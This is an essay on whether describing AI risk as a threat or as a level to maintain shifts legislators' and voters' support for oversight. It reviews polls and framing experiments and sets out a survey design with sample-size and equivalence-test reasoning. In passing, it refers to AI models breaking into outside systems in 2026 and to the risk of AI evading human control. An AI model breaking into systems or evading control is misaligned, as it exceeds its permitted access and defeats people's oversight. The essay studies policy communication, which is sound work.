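More recent surveys of legislators are scarce. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation, and 8% wanted none. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 8% would be two people. The poll preceded the summer's AI break-ins, so it can't show whether they changed any legislators' views.

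In 2025, state legislatures considered more than 1,000 bills related to AI, and 38 states passed roughly 100 laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*). By June 2026, states had retreated from some broader proposals but were examining how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe (Fortune, 2026). These totals do not show which descriptions of the risks persuaded legislators.

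The same is true of individual bills. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, the group that briefs lawmakers on extinction, drafted a British bill to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. The threat description evidently did not deter Sobel, but he might have introduced a bill to maintain human control just as readily. Bills of this type also rarely become law.

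### A change of argument in Idaho

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators argued over four AI measures. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Its supporters first warned that such software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, and one called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The supporters then made transparency their main argument, saying that people needed to see how the software worked. The bill had only narrowly passed its committee, but the Republican-dominated legislature later passed it unanimously.

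This resembles a switch from a threat to a level, because bias is a harm to prevent and transparency is a good condition to secure, although nobody proposed a measurable minimum. The more positive description may not be why the votes were won.

However, the bill also changed. The original version required developers to show that their software was free from bias, while the final one only required public access to information about it. Legislators who had objected to the first requirement no longer had to accept it. The new argument may have helped, but the weaker bill alone could explain the result.

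In the other cases, concerns about racial bias did not always split the parties. A Colorado bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote in 2021 after a debate about discrimination. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won support from both parties, although discrimination was again among the concerns. Six academics testified or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and none testified on the insurance bill. Who describes a risk may therefore matter as well as how they describe it, but the bills also differed in subject and in the companies they affected.

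### Voting for money

In a related task in which reporters asked for an answer, Sheffer and colleagues told politicians and citizens that a $500 million loan programme for small businesses had returned less than planned. They then asked whether to spend another $100 million on extending it. An estimated 84% of 382 politicians voted for the extension, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep spending because of past losses. But if past losses drove the votes, a larger loss should have increased support. Support among politicians was 81% when the shortfall was $200 million and 86% when it was $50 million, a difference that could be due to chance. The question also included a forecast that the extension would recover the shortfall and return the new money, so anyone who believed the forecast had a good reason to vote yes.

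The result shows that politicians were more willing than citizens to keep paying for an existing programme. If the same is true of AI, a government that already has an inspectorate may find it easier to get money to maintain oversight than a government without one would to create it. But the experiment did not compare a warning with a target, and the $100 million was hypothetical.

Research on how performance figures affect real budgets offers little more guidance. Demaj designed the budget experiment with legislators in *What Can Performance Information Do to Legislators?* partly because earlier studies had contradicted each other and mostly relied on people's own accounts of how they used such figures. An oversight index would be a performance figure, but no published experiment appears to have asked officials to set a budget for AI oversight in response to one.

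## Does the effect survive counterarguments and time?

In most framing experiments on the public, people read one message, saw no counterarguments, and answered questions immediately. A senator deciding on an AI bill hears from both AI companies and their critics, and may vote months after hearing a warning. Such experiments can therefore overstate a message's effect in politics.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning about AI raises support for a bill by eight percentage points, an argument against the bill lowers it by six, and each effect halves every two weeks. An experimenter who tests only the warning will find an eight-point increase. If people hear both messages on the same day, support rises by two points. If they hear the opposing argument four weeks after the warning, only two points of the warning's effect remain, so support ends up four points lower than it started.

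### When both sides speak

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, framing had medium effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. Psychologists usually call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of about 0.5 medium.

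Even the medium effect probably overestimates the difference between threat and level framing, because most political framing experiments use emphasis framing. Sahn and colleagues changed only the wording of a problem and found effects of 0.16 to 0.36 SDs, and their participants saw no counterarguments.

Messages can be useful even if their effect under competition is small, because two opposing messages may each have a large effect and cancel out. In that case, a campaign that stopped warning people about AI would leave its opponents' message unanswered and could lose a lot of support.

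The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out the main theory of competing frames in 2007. In their account, a consideration such as "AI could escape human control" affects someone's opinion only if the person understands it and it comes to mind. People who are motivated to think about the issue also ask whether it is a good reason. Hearing an opposing message encourages people to ask this, so the quality of the reasons matters more than when they hear only one side. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when people read the weak one more often.

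If the theory applies to AI, advocates should worry less about whether they describe a risk as a threat or a level than about the best reply to that description. The obvious reply to a threat is that the forecast is speculative. If advocates describe a level to maintain, opponents can use the advocates' own figure to say that the problem is under control as long as the level is above the floor.

When two framings differ only in wording, opponents can also counter the effect by stating the complementary figure. In DeKay's experiment, describing both outcomes shrank the framing gap by more than half.

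### The argument that regulation would let China win

The best-known argument against strict AI rules in the United States is that they would let China take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser.

The argument resembles a level description, because it treats America's lead as a good condition that the country should maintain.

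Swartz works for Change Research, the polling company that ran the survey he describes. In April 2026 the company asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting America's lead. A majority preferred stricter rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

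In March 2025 the company had put a similar choice to 2,299 voters. A majority, again including voters of both parties, preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Most respondents also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress, so indifference to the race does not explain their preference for regulation.

The April question may have understated the argument's force, because losing the lead was only a possibility. A politician opposing a bill would probably say that China will win, and might add what that would mean for jobs or national security. A risk that specific might be unacceptable to voters who accept a vague risk to America's position.

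The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, published its own poll of 1,007 likely voters as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On 10 and 11 June 2026, it had respondents choose between pairs of policies. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
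| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centres with safeguards or without AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centres with safeguards or a ban on them | 47% | 38% |

The mandatory standards option would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, and it named two extreme risks to prevent, AI creating bioweapons and AI evading human control. The option without regulation made users responsible for everything. That wording is unattractive, and someone who opposes regulation would more likely have mentioned innovation or China. The 78% to 8% result therefore shows how standards fare against an unattractively worded alternative, and none of the seven choices includes losing to China.

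In the data centre questions, support for a ban depended on the alternative. When the other option was a local data centre without AI-specific rules, 57% wanted a ban. When it was a data centre with safeguards, support fell to 38%, although the description of the ban was identical. The second alternative was a better policy, which gave people a good reason to change their answer, so this 19-point drop isn't a framing effect.

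Forced choices of this kind measure what people prefer under a stated trade-off. They can't show how much the China argument lowers support for regulation, because that would require asking a random half of the sample the same question without mentioning China. They also can't show whether support falls less in response to the argument when the risk is described as a threat or as a level to maintain. Pollsters would have to vary the description of the risk and keep the rest of the question the same.

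The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether they agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which is closer to a level to maintain. Eighty-six percent agreed, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. That is higher than the 78% who chose mandatory standards over no regulation, but people often find it easier to agree with a statement than to choose between two policies. The statement also included no drawbacks, and people who want an off switch may change their minds after hearing that Chinese systems won't have one.

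### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about competition with China on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the two countries investing billions of dollars. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or one of three short news articles:

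- The nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
- The arms-race article warned that the competition could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies, each presented with its drawback: investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and working hard to cooperate with China even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

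Of the three articles, only the one on the arms race had a clear effect: it lowered support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% drop but also call it slight, so the figure may mean 0.27 points on the answer scale. The nationalist article, which is closest to today's China argument, did not detectably change support for either policy.

That is weak evidence that the China argument fails. The comparison group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the nationalist article may have added little to what people were already thinking about. The policies also concerned military spending and cooperation, and someone can oppose both an arms race and new rules for companies.

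The result for the common-humanity article is harder to explain, because it warned of the same war as the arms-race article but did not have the same effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, the appeal to humanity may have softened the warning, or one result may be due to chance. As in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, mentioning a catastrophe did not by itself change opinion much.

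An appeal to maintain a level makes sense only to people who believe the level exists. In 2018 many Americans did not think their country had a lead in AI to maintain. In a separate question, 46% rated American AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 52% of those asked about China gave Chinese research one of those ratings. "Keep our lead" would have sounded odd to people who saw no lead. Opinions may have changed a great deal since then, but the same difficulty applies to appeals to maintain human oversight.

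Each person in the experiment read at most one article, so Zhang and Dafoe did not test what happens when someone hears both a warning about an arms race and a demand to beat China. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), though people who had read the arms-race article were more likely to see the policies as alternatives. An advocate who wants a warning to outweigh the China argument may have to explain why the country can't pursue both policies.

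### How long an effect lasts

A warning matters only if its effect on opinion lasts until somebody votes, answers a poll or sets a budget. Experiments that have followed people over time suggest that many effects last for days or weeks, but there is little evidence that the effect of a single message lasts for months.

Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese tested the effect of news frames after delays of up to two weeks and found it surprisingly persistent, especially among people with moderate political knowledge. But in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the effects on policy views had disappeared after about two months, though most were initially so small that even a slight decline could have made them undetectable.

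In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman studied how people respond to opposing messages received days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the recent message because the effect of the first had faded. But people who formed a considered opinion as they read had more stable views and gave more weight to what they had read first.

If this holds for AI, the timing of a message could matter more than its format for people who rarely think about the subject. A level published the week before a vote might influence them more than a much more frightening warning from the spring. Someone who follows AI policy closely, such as a committee staff member, is more likely to keep an opinion formed months earlier.

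### Whether a first warning is harder to undo

A later message can have more influence because the effect of an earlier one has faded, but some frames may also be harder to replace than others. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Alison Ledgerwood and the political scientist Amber Boydstun found that people who first thought about a problem in terms of lives lost had more difficulty switching to lives saved than people who switched in the other direction.

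Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, tested whether the same is true of political candidates. They recruited 1,257 American adults who supported or leaned towards one of the two main parties, and analysed the answers of 1,212. Participants read about a governor running for re-election in a state where budget cuts had put 10,000 jobs at risk. Some read that 40% of the jobs had been saved under the governor, and others that 60% had been lost. They rated the two candidates, then read the same result described the other way and rated them again.

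Among people who did not know the candidates' parties, switching from "saved" to "lost" changed ratings by an average of 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.2 points for switching from "lost" to "saved." The gap of about eight points is 0.40 SDs.

The pattern also appeared when participants knew the governors' parties. They strongly preferred a governor from their own party, but the negative description was still harder to undo. The researchers found no sign that party labels changed the size of the difference, although they had fewer participants than planned and could have missed a modest change.

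For AI, this could favor threat descriptions. If people first hear that oversight is failing, a company that later gives a reassuring figure may not fully reverse their opinion. A critic who restates a government's reassuring figure negatively may change people's minds more easily.

The advantage has limits, because even people who started with "60% lost" moved 12 points after reading one positive sentence, about 60% as far as the other group. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing and similarly concluded that its effects are powerful but not inevitable, since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

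The negative wording may also have had more effect because "60% lost" was the larger figure in the governor example. With oversight, the larger figure is positive, so "reviewers cannot reverse 8%" may do little to change the impression left by "reviewers can reverse 92%".

The direction of the bias can change. In *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017) found that the negative description was harder to undo when people faced a potential loss, but the positive one was harder to undo when they faced a potential gain in an unfamiliar scenario. Keeping oversight from falling below a set level concerns a potential loss, so a negative first description should be harder to undo. Raising oversight to a level it has never reached is closer to a potential gain, so a positive first description might last longer.

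Changing a name does not remove a bad first impression either. In two experiments, *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* compared switching to a different object with giving the same object a new name. Only switching to a different object reduced the negativity bias. A government whose "AI oversight index" has a bad reputation would therefore gain little by renaming it an "AI confidence index". If it started measuring something else, such as how quickly hospitals correct AI mistakes, the old reputation might do less damage.

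### Repeated readings and a single warning

Supporters of level descriptions could argue that the effect of these descriptions lasts better than that of threats. A threat may lose its power when nothing happens, but an official index gives people a new reason to think about oversight each time the government publishes it. The first step of this argument has some support. Boydstun and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that a later frame tends to override an earlier one unless repetition or something else has reinforced the earlier frame.

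Extending the eight-point warning example shows why repetition could matter so much. Suppose each monthly reading of an index raises support for oversight by only three points, and effects still halve every two weeks, so a quarter of each effect remains after four weeks.

| Time | Effect of one warning | Effect of the index, just after a reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 weeks | 2.0 | 3.8 |
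| 8 weeks | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 12 weeks | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The index's effect on support exceeds the warning's within a month, even though a single reading has less than half the effect of the warning. But this result depends on the table's assumption that every reading increases support. If readings above the floor reassure people, that effect could also accumulate. If each reading lowered support by three points, the same calculation would leave support about four points lower after three months.

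A steady reading may also have no effect. Newspapers may stop reporting that oversight is "still at 92%" even while the government keeps publishing the figure. The index would then attract attention mainly when the figure dropped, which is when it would most resemble a warning.

The comparison is also biased against threats, because campaigners can repeat a warning, and a government may publish a level only once. Events can also renew a threat. AI rose on voters' list of priorities in the months after AI models broke into outside systems in 2026. Still, a statistics office required to publish a monthly figure will do so even in quiet periods, when campaigners and journalists may have moved on.

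A year without a catastrophe should not make a long-term warning much less credible. Suppose someone warns of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years. The first year has a 99% chance of passing without one, and if it does, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining nine years is still about 9%. People who relax after that first year have probably forgotten or misunderstood the warning, since they have seen almost no evidence against it.

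Bad readings might stay in people's minds longer than good ones. A research project summarised on Grantome proposed to study this with mock news stories about the economy. After a recession, news reports move from losses to gains, and if the losses are harder to forget, good news may do less to improve people's view of the economy. In the same way, an oversight index that fell to 80 and recovered to 92 might leave people more worried than one that stayed at 92. That would help advocates of continued spending but make it harder for a government to get credit for fixing the problem.

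No published study appears to have tested whether repeated measurements keep an AI risk in people's minds longer than a warning does. The studies of delay and repetition used political messages rather than a regularly updated index. Participants in the study by Boydstun and colleagues read both descriptions within a five-minute survey.

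## How an experiment could compare the two descriptions

A survey experiment could directly compare threat and level descriptions of an AI risk, which no published study has done. Each participant would read one text, chosen at random from four short texts about human oversight of AI and one about a different topic. Everyone would then answer the same questions.

### Four texts with the same facts

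The texts below cross the two formats with two ways of stating the figures, which are invented.

| | Threat | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive figures | AI threatens to erode human oversight. People can now reverse 92% of AI systems' important decisions. Without new rules, experts expect that share to fall to 80% by 2030. They consider 90% the safe minimum. | We need to maintain human oversight of AI. People should be able to reverse at least 90% of AI systems' important decisions, which experts consider the safe minimum. The share is now 92%. Without new rules, experts expect it to be 80% in 2030. |
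| Negative figures | AI threatens to erode human oversight. People now cannot reverse 8% of AI systems' important decisions. Without new rules, experts expect that share to rise to 20% by 2030. They consider 10% the safe maximum. | We need to maintain human oversight of AI. The share of AI systems' important decisions that people cannot reverse should be 10% or less, which experts consider the safe maximum. The share is now 8%. Without new rules, experts expect it to be 20% in 2030. |

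All four texts give the present situation, the forecast and the safe limit, and none names a culprit. The formats still differ slightly in tone because the threat descriptions use "threatens" and "erode", which are negative words even next to a positive figure. A text without them would hardly be a threat description, so no experiment can completely separate the format from its tone.

Before the question about policy, everyone would read the same two sentences: "A proposed federal programme would spend $2 billion a year on independent audits of whether people can reverse AI systems' decisions. Experts expect it to achieve its aim." These sentences should not be adapted to each format, because the wording of a policy's aim can affect support by itself. Sahn and colleagues cite an experiment on the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed change to the American constitution. Support was higher when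 people read that the amendment would "help eliminate discrimination" against women than when they read that it would "improve the rights of women".

### What each comparison would show

- **Threat against level.** Each format appears once with positive figures and once with negative ones, so a difference between the formats could not come from the figures or from different facts.
- **Positive against negative figures.** This would show whether the effect of negative wording on American social problems extends to AI.
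- **Each format against the unrelated text.** People who read nothing about AI oversight provide a baseline, which would show whether threats alarm readers or levels reassure them.

The unrelated text should be as long as the others, so that researchers who exclude people for reading too fast exclude them from every group, not just the groups that read about AI.

Asking people how much the text changed their minds would be cheaper than including a baseline group, but the answers would be unreliable. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how their attitude has changed often seem to report their current attitude instead. Someone who has always feared AI may therefore say the text made them afraid, even if it had no effect.

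A small extra group could read a long, deliberately frightening text to check that one reading session can change people's views at all. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* included a danger packet for this purpose. If even the frightening text changes nothing, the questions may be too insensitive to detect any difference between describing risks as threats and describing them as levels to maintain.

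### What readers infer from a format

Two descriptions that state the same facts can still lead readers to different beliefs about things neither mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed this with 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and an American ally, although the text mentioned none of these things. If they opposed attacking it, the reason could have been the alliance they imagined rather than the fact that it was a democracy.

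A reader of "we need to maintain human oversight" might similarly assume that the government already has a legal minimum, or that the writer is a neutral official. Dafoe and colleagues recommend detecting such assumptions with placebo questions, which ask about background facts that the factor being studied could not have changed. An experiment on AI could ask, "What share of AI systems' decisions could people reverse five years ago?" A text's format cannot change the past, so if people who read the threat version and people who read the level version answer differently, they have inferred something from the format.

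Preventing these inferences is harder. Asking people to treat the nuclear scenario as abstract did not help. Adding details about trade and alliances mostly corrected beliefs about those topics and closely related ones. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. An assassin's bullet either killed the president and the army took over, or it only wounded him and democracy survived.

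An experiment on AI risks could tell half of the participants that a computer had picked the wording of their text at random. If describing the risks as threats causes more concern only among participants who were not told this, readers are probably treating the choice of wording as a hint from the writer. Random selection may not remove such inferences entirely, though. In an experiment that allocated childcare places by lottery, winners and losers still formed slightly different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because winners assumed there were more places.

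Mentioning the random wording could also reveal what the study is about and lead people to give the answers they think researchers want. This is probably a minor problem. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people the researchers' intentions did not change the results.

An advocate who only wants to know which text works better can skip this step. Readers outside the experiment also draw conclusions from a writer's choice of words, so those conclusions are part of the effect the advocate cares about.

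### Five outcomes, from opinion to action

The questions would start with an opinion that costs nothing and end with real money:

1. *Seriousness.* How serious is this problem, from 1 to 7?
2. *Rank.* Where does AI oversight come in a list of ten issues that includes inflation, health care and crime?
3. *Budget.* How would you divide a fixed number of credits among ten government programmes, including the AI audits?
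4. *Support.* Do you approve of the $2 billion audit programme?
5. *Donation.* If you win $100 in a lottery, how much of it will you give to a group that works on AI oversight?

The third question matters most for measuring whether people think a risk is worth funding. On a rating scale, someone can give all ten programmes top priority, so a frightening text could raise the rating for AI even if the reader wouldn't cut another programme to fund it. With a fixed budget, giving more to AI means giving less to another programme.

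Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether giving people a limited budget for votes makes their answers more informative. They asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, such as gun control and a border wall. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group also rated how important each policy was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. The price rose with the square of the number of votes, so one vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

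With this price rule, the fourth vote on a policy costs 7 more credits and the tenth costs 19 more, so people have to decide whether each extra vote is worth it. Someone could spend all their credits on ten votes for one policy or on five votes for each of four policies. If every vote cost the same, a person who cared only slightly more about one policy might put all their credits on it.

Participants could then donate any lottery winnings to campaign groups on guns or immigration. The votes predicted these donations better than the simple ratings did. Adding the importance question also seemed to help, but less consistently. Many people who gave gun control the strongest rating donated little, and these people tended to buy fewer votes.

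This is good evidence for making people choose, but the participants voted on policies rather than dividing public money. Cavaillé and colleagues did not test a plain division of dollars, which would look more like a real budget and be easier to explain. Their version required a 90-second video, and they lost about 10% of the data from the group that used it, compared with 4% from the others. The proposed experiment should still use their version, because it has a record of predicting behaviour, and recruit extra people to make up for the lost data.

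Their donation method is also cheap. They drew 40 winners of $100, for a total of $4,000, whereas paying every participant $100 would have cost more than $350,000. They offered recipient groups on both sides of each issue, and an AI study should do the same, for example by including one group that wants stricter rules and one that wants faster development.

A yes-or-no action, such as signing a petition, is harder to study because few people take it. If 3% of people who read the level description and 4% of those who read the threat description signed, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The amount donated may be more informative, since it can vary from $0 to $100.

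Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. With five independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 23%.

### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d SDs at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

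The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of reaching it. The SD does not appear separately because d is already measured in SDs.

| Difference to detect (SDs) | An effect of about this size | People needed per format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 | Negative wording on the seriousness of social problems | 200 |
| 0.16 | Negative wording on their priority for government | 613 |
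| 0.10 | Message framing on persuasion | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | Attribute framing of food on intentions | 6,280 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. Each format has two texts, so 613 people per format means about 307 per text.

Planning for an effect of 0.16 would be optimistic. That effect came from changing positive figures to negative ones, and those figures are balanced in the comparison between threats and levels, so the remaining difference could easily be smaller. A target of 0.10 seems a reasonable compromise between detecting a small effect and limiting the study's cost.

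Establishing whether negative figures matter more in threats than in levels would be harder. It requires estimating a difference between two differences, which is twice as uncertain as the simple comparison of formats, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people.

### What a null result would mean

If a study recruits 100 people per format and the true effect of format on how they divide the budget is 0.16 SDs, the study has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. A null result would be likely whether or not format had this effect, so it wouldn't show that format doesn't matter.

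Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied only on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the true effect is above −0.10 and below +0.10. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can treat the formats as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds.

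For example, suppose the observed difference is 0.02 SDs. With 100 people per format, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.25, so the threat format could be noticeably better or worse. With 1,713 per format, it runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, which rules out any effect as large as 0.10. According to Lakens, 1,713 people per format also gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.10 SDs if the true effect is zero.

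By the same calculation, the null results on policy wording do not rule out a modest effect. Sahn and colleagues had 412 to 450 people for each bill, so even if average support for its two versions had been identical, an effect of up to about 0.16 standard deviations would still have been possible.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 points in mood and the researchers care only about differences of at least half a point. The result is inconclusive with 15 people per group, but with 200 the difference is clearly not zero, and the equivalence test narrowly rules out a difference of half a point or more. A tutorial by Isager describes three-sided testing, an extension that also checks whether an effect is clearly larger than the smallest one that matters.

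Choosing the equivalence bounds requires political as well as statistical judgment. When about half of people support a measure, 0.10 SDs is five percentage points, which could decide a close referendum but would hardly affect a bill that already has 75% support. Researchers should set the bounds before they see the data, so that they can't widen them until the formats look equivalent.

With 1,713 people in each of the two formats and 1,713 in the baseline group, the experiment needs 5,139 usable responses. If it loses 10% of participants, as the credit task did, the researchers should recruit about 5,700 people.

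### A second risk, later questions and a reply

Testing a second AI risk would show whether the result applies beyond human oversight. A result from one risk could be misleading, because the effect of negative wording was much larger for marine debris than for the other social problems. Jobs would be a good choice for the second risk, because they feel more personal and employment figures are familiar. The experiment should also vary the figures. Sahn and colleagues chose issues with an 80–20 split partly because earlier studies had found larger effects when the two figures were further apart.

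Asking participants the same questions again after four weeks would show whether an effect lasts long enough to matter for a vote. Many participants will not return, and the effect will probably have faded by then. If half return, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations. A team that cares mainly about lasting effects should therefore start with a larger sample.

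To test whether the effect of each format withstands counterarguments, half of each group could read one before answering. Both formats should face the same counterargument, such as the claim that audits would help China overtake America. If the threat format's advantage disappears after people read it, an advocate could not count on that advantage in a real debate. A separate test could pair each format with its most natural rebuttal, but differences in the results could then come from the rebuttals as well as the formats.

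Even these additions would not show how many people will notice a text outside a survey. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The information changed attitudes in the experiments, but the announcements had a detectable effect only on people who had been exposed to them. If a text describing a threat raises its readers' concern by 0.16 SDs and a fifth of the public reads it, the average effect on the public is about 0.03 SDs.

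### Running it with officials

Testing a sample of officials would show whether advocates need different texts for ministries and the public. The main obstacle is recruiting enough of them. If one in ten of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators took part, the study would have about 365 legislators per format and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 standard deviations or more.

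Researchers could get more from a small sample by dropping the negative figures and having each official respond to both formats. Each official would read one text about a threat to oversight and one about a level of jobs to maintain, or the same formats with the topics swapped. The order of the texts should be random, because the first could influence how officials read the second.

The donation would also have to change. *Elite Experiments* (Duck of Minerva, 2021), written by researchers who have run such studies, warns that many officials may not be allowed to accept payment and suggests offering them the findings instead. In place of a donation, the experimenters could record whether an official asks for a briefing on AI audits. The article also reports that anonymity makes officials more willing to take part, so the experimenters should collect these requests on a separate page that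 records only which text the official read.
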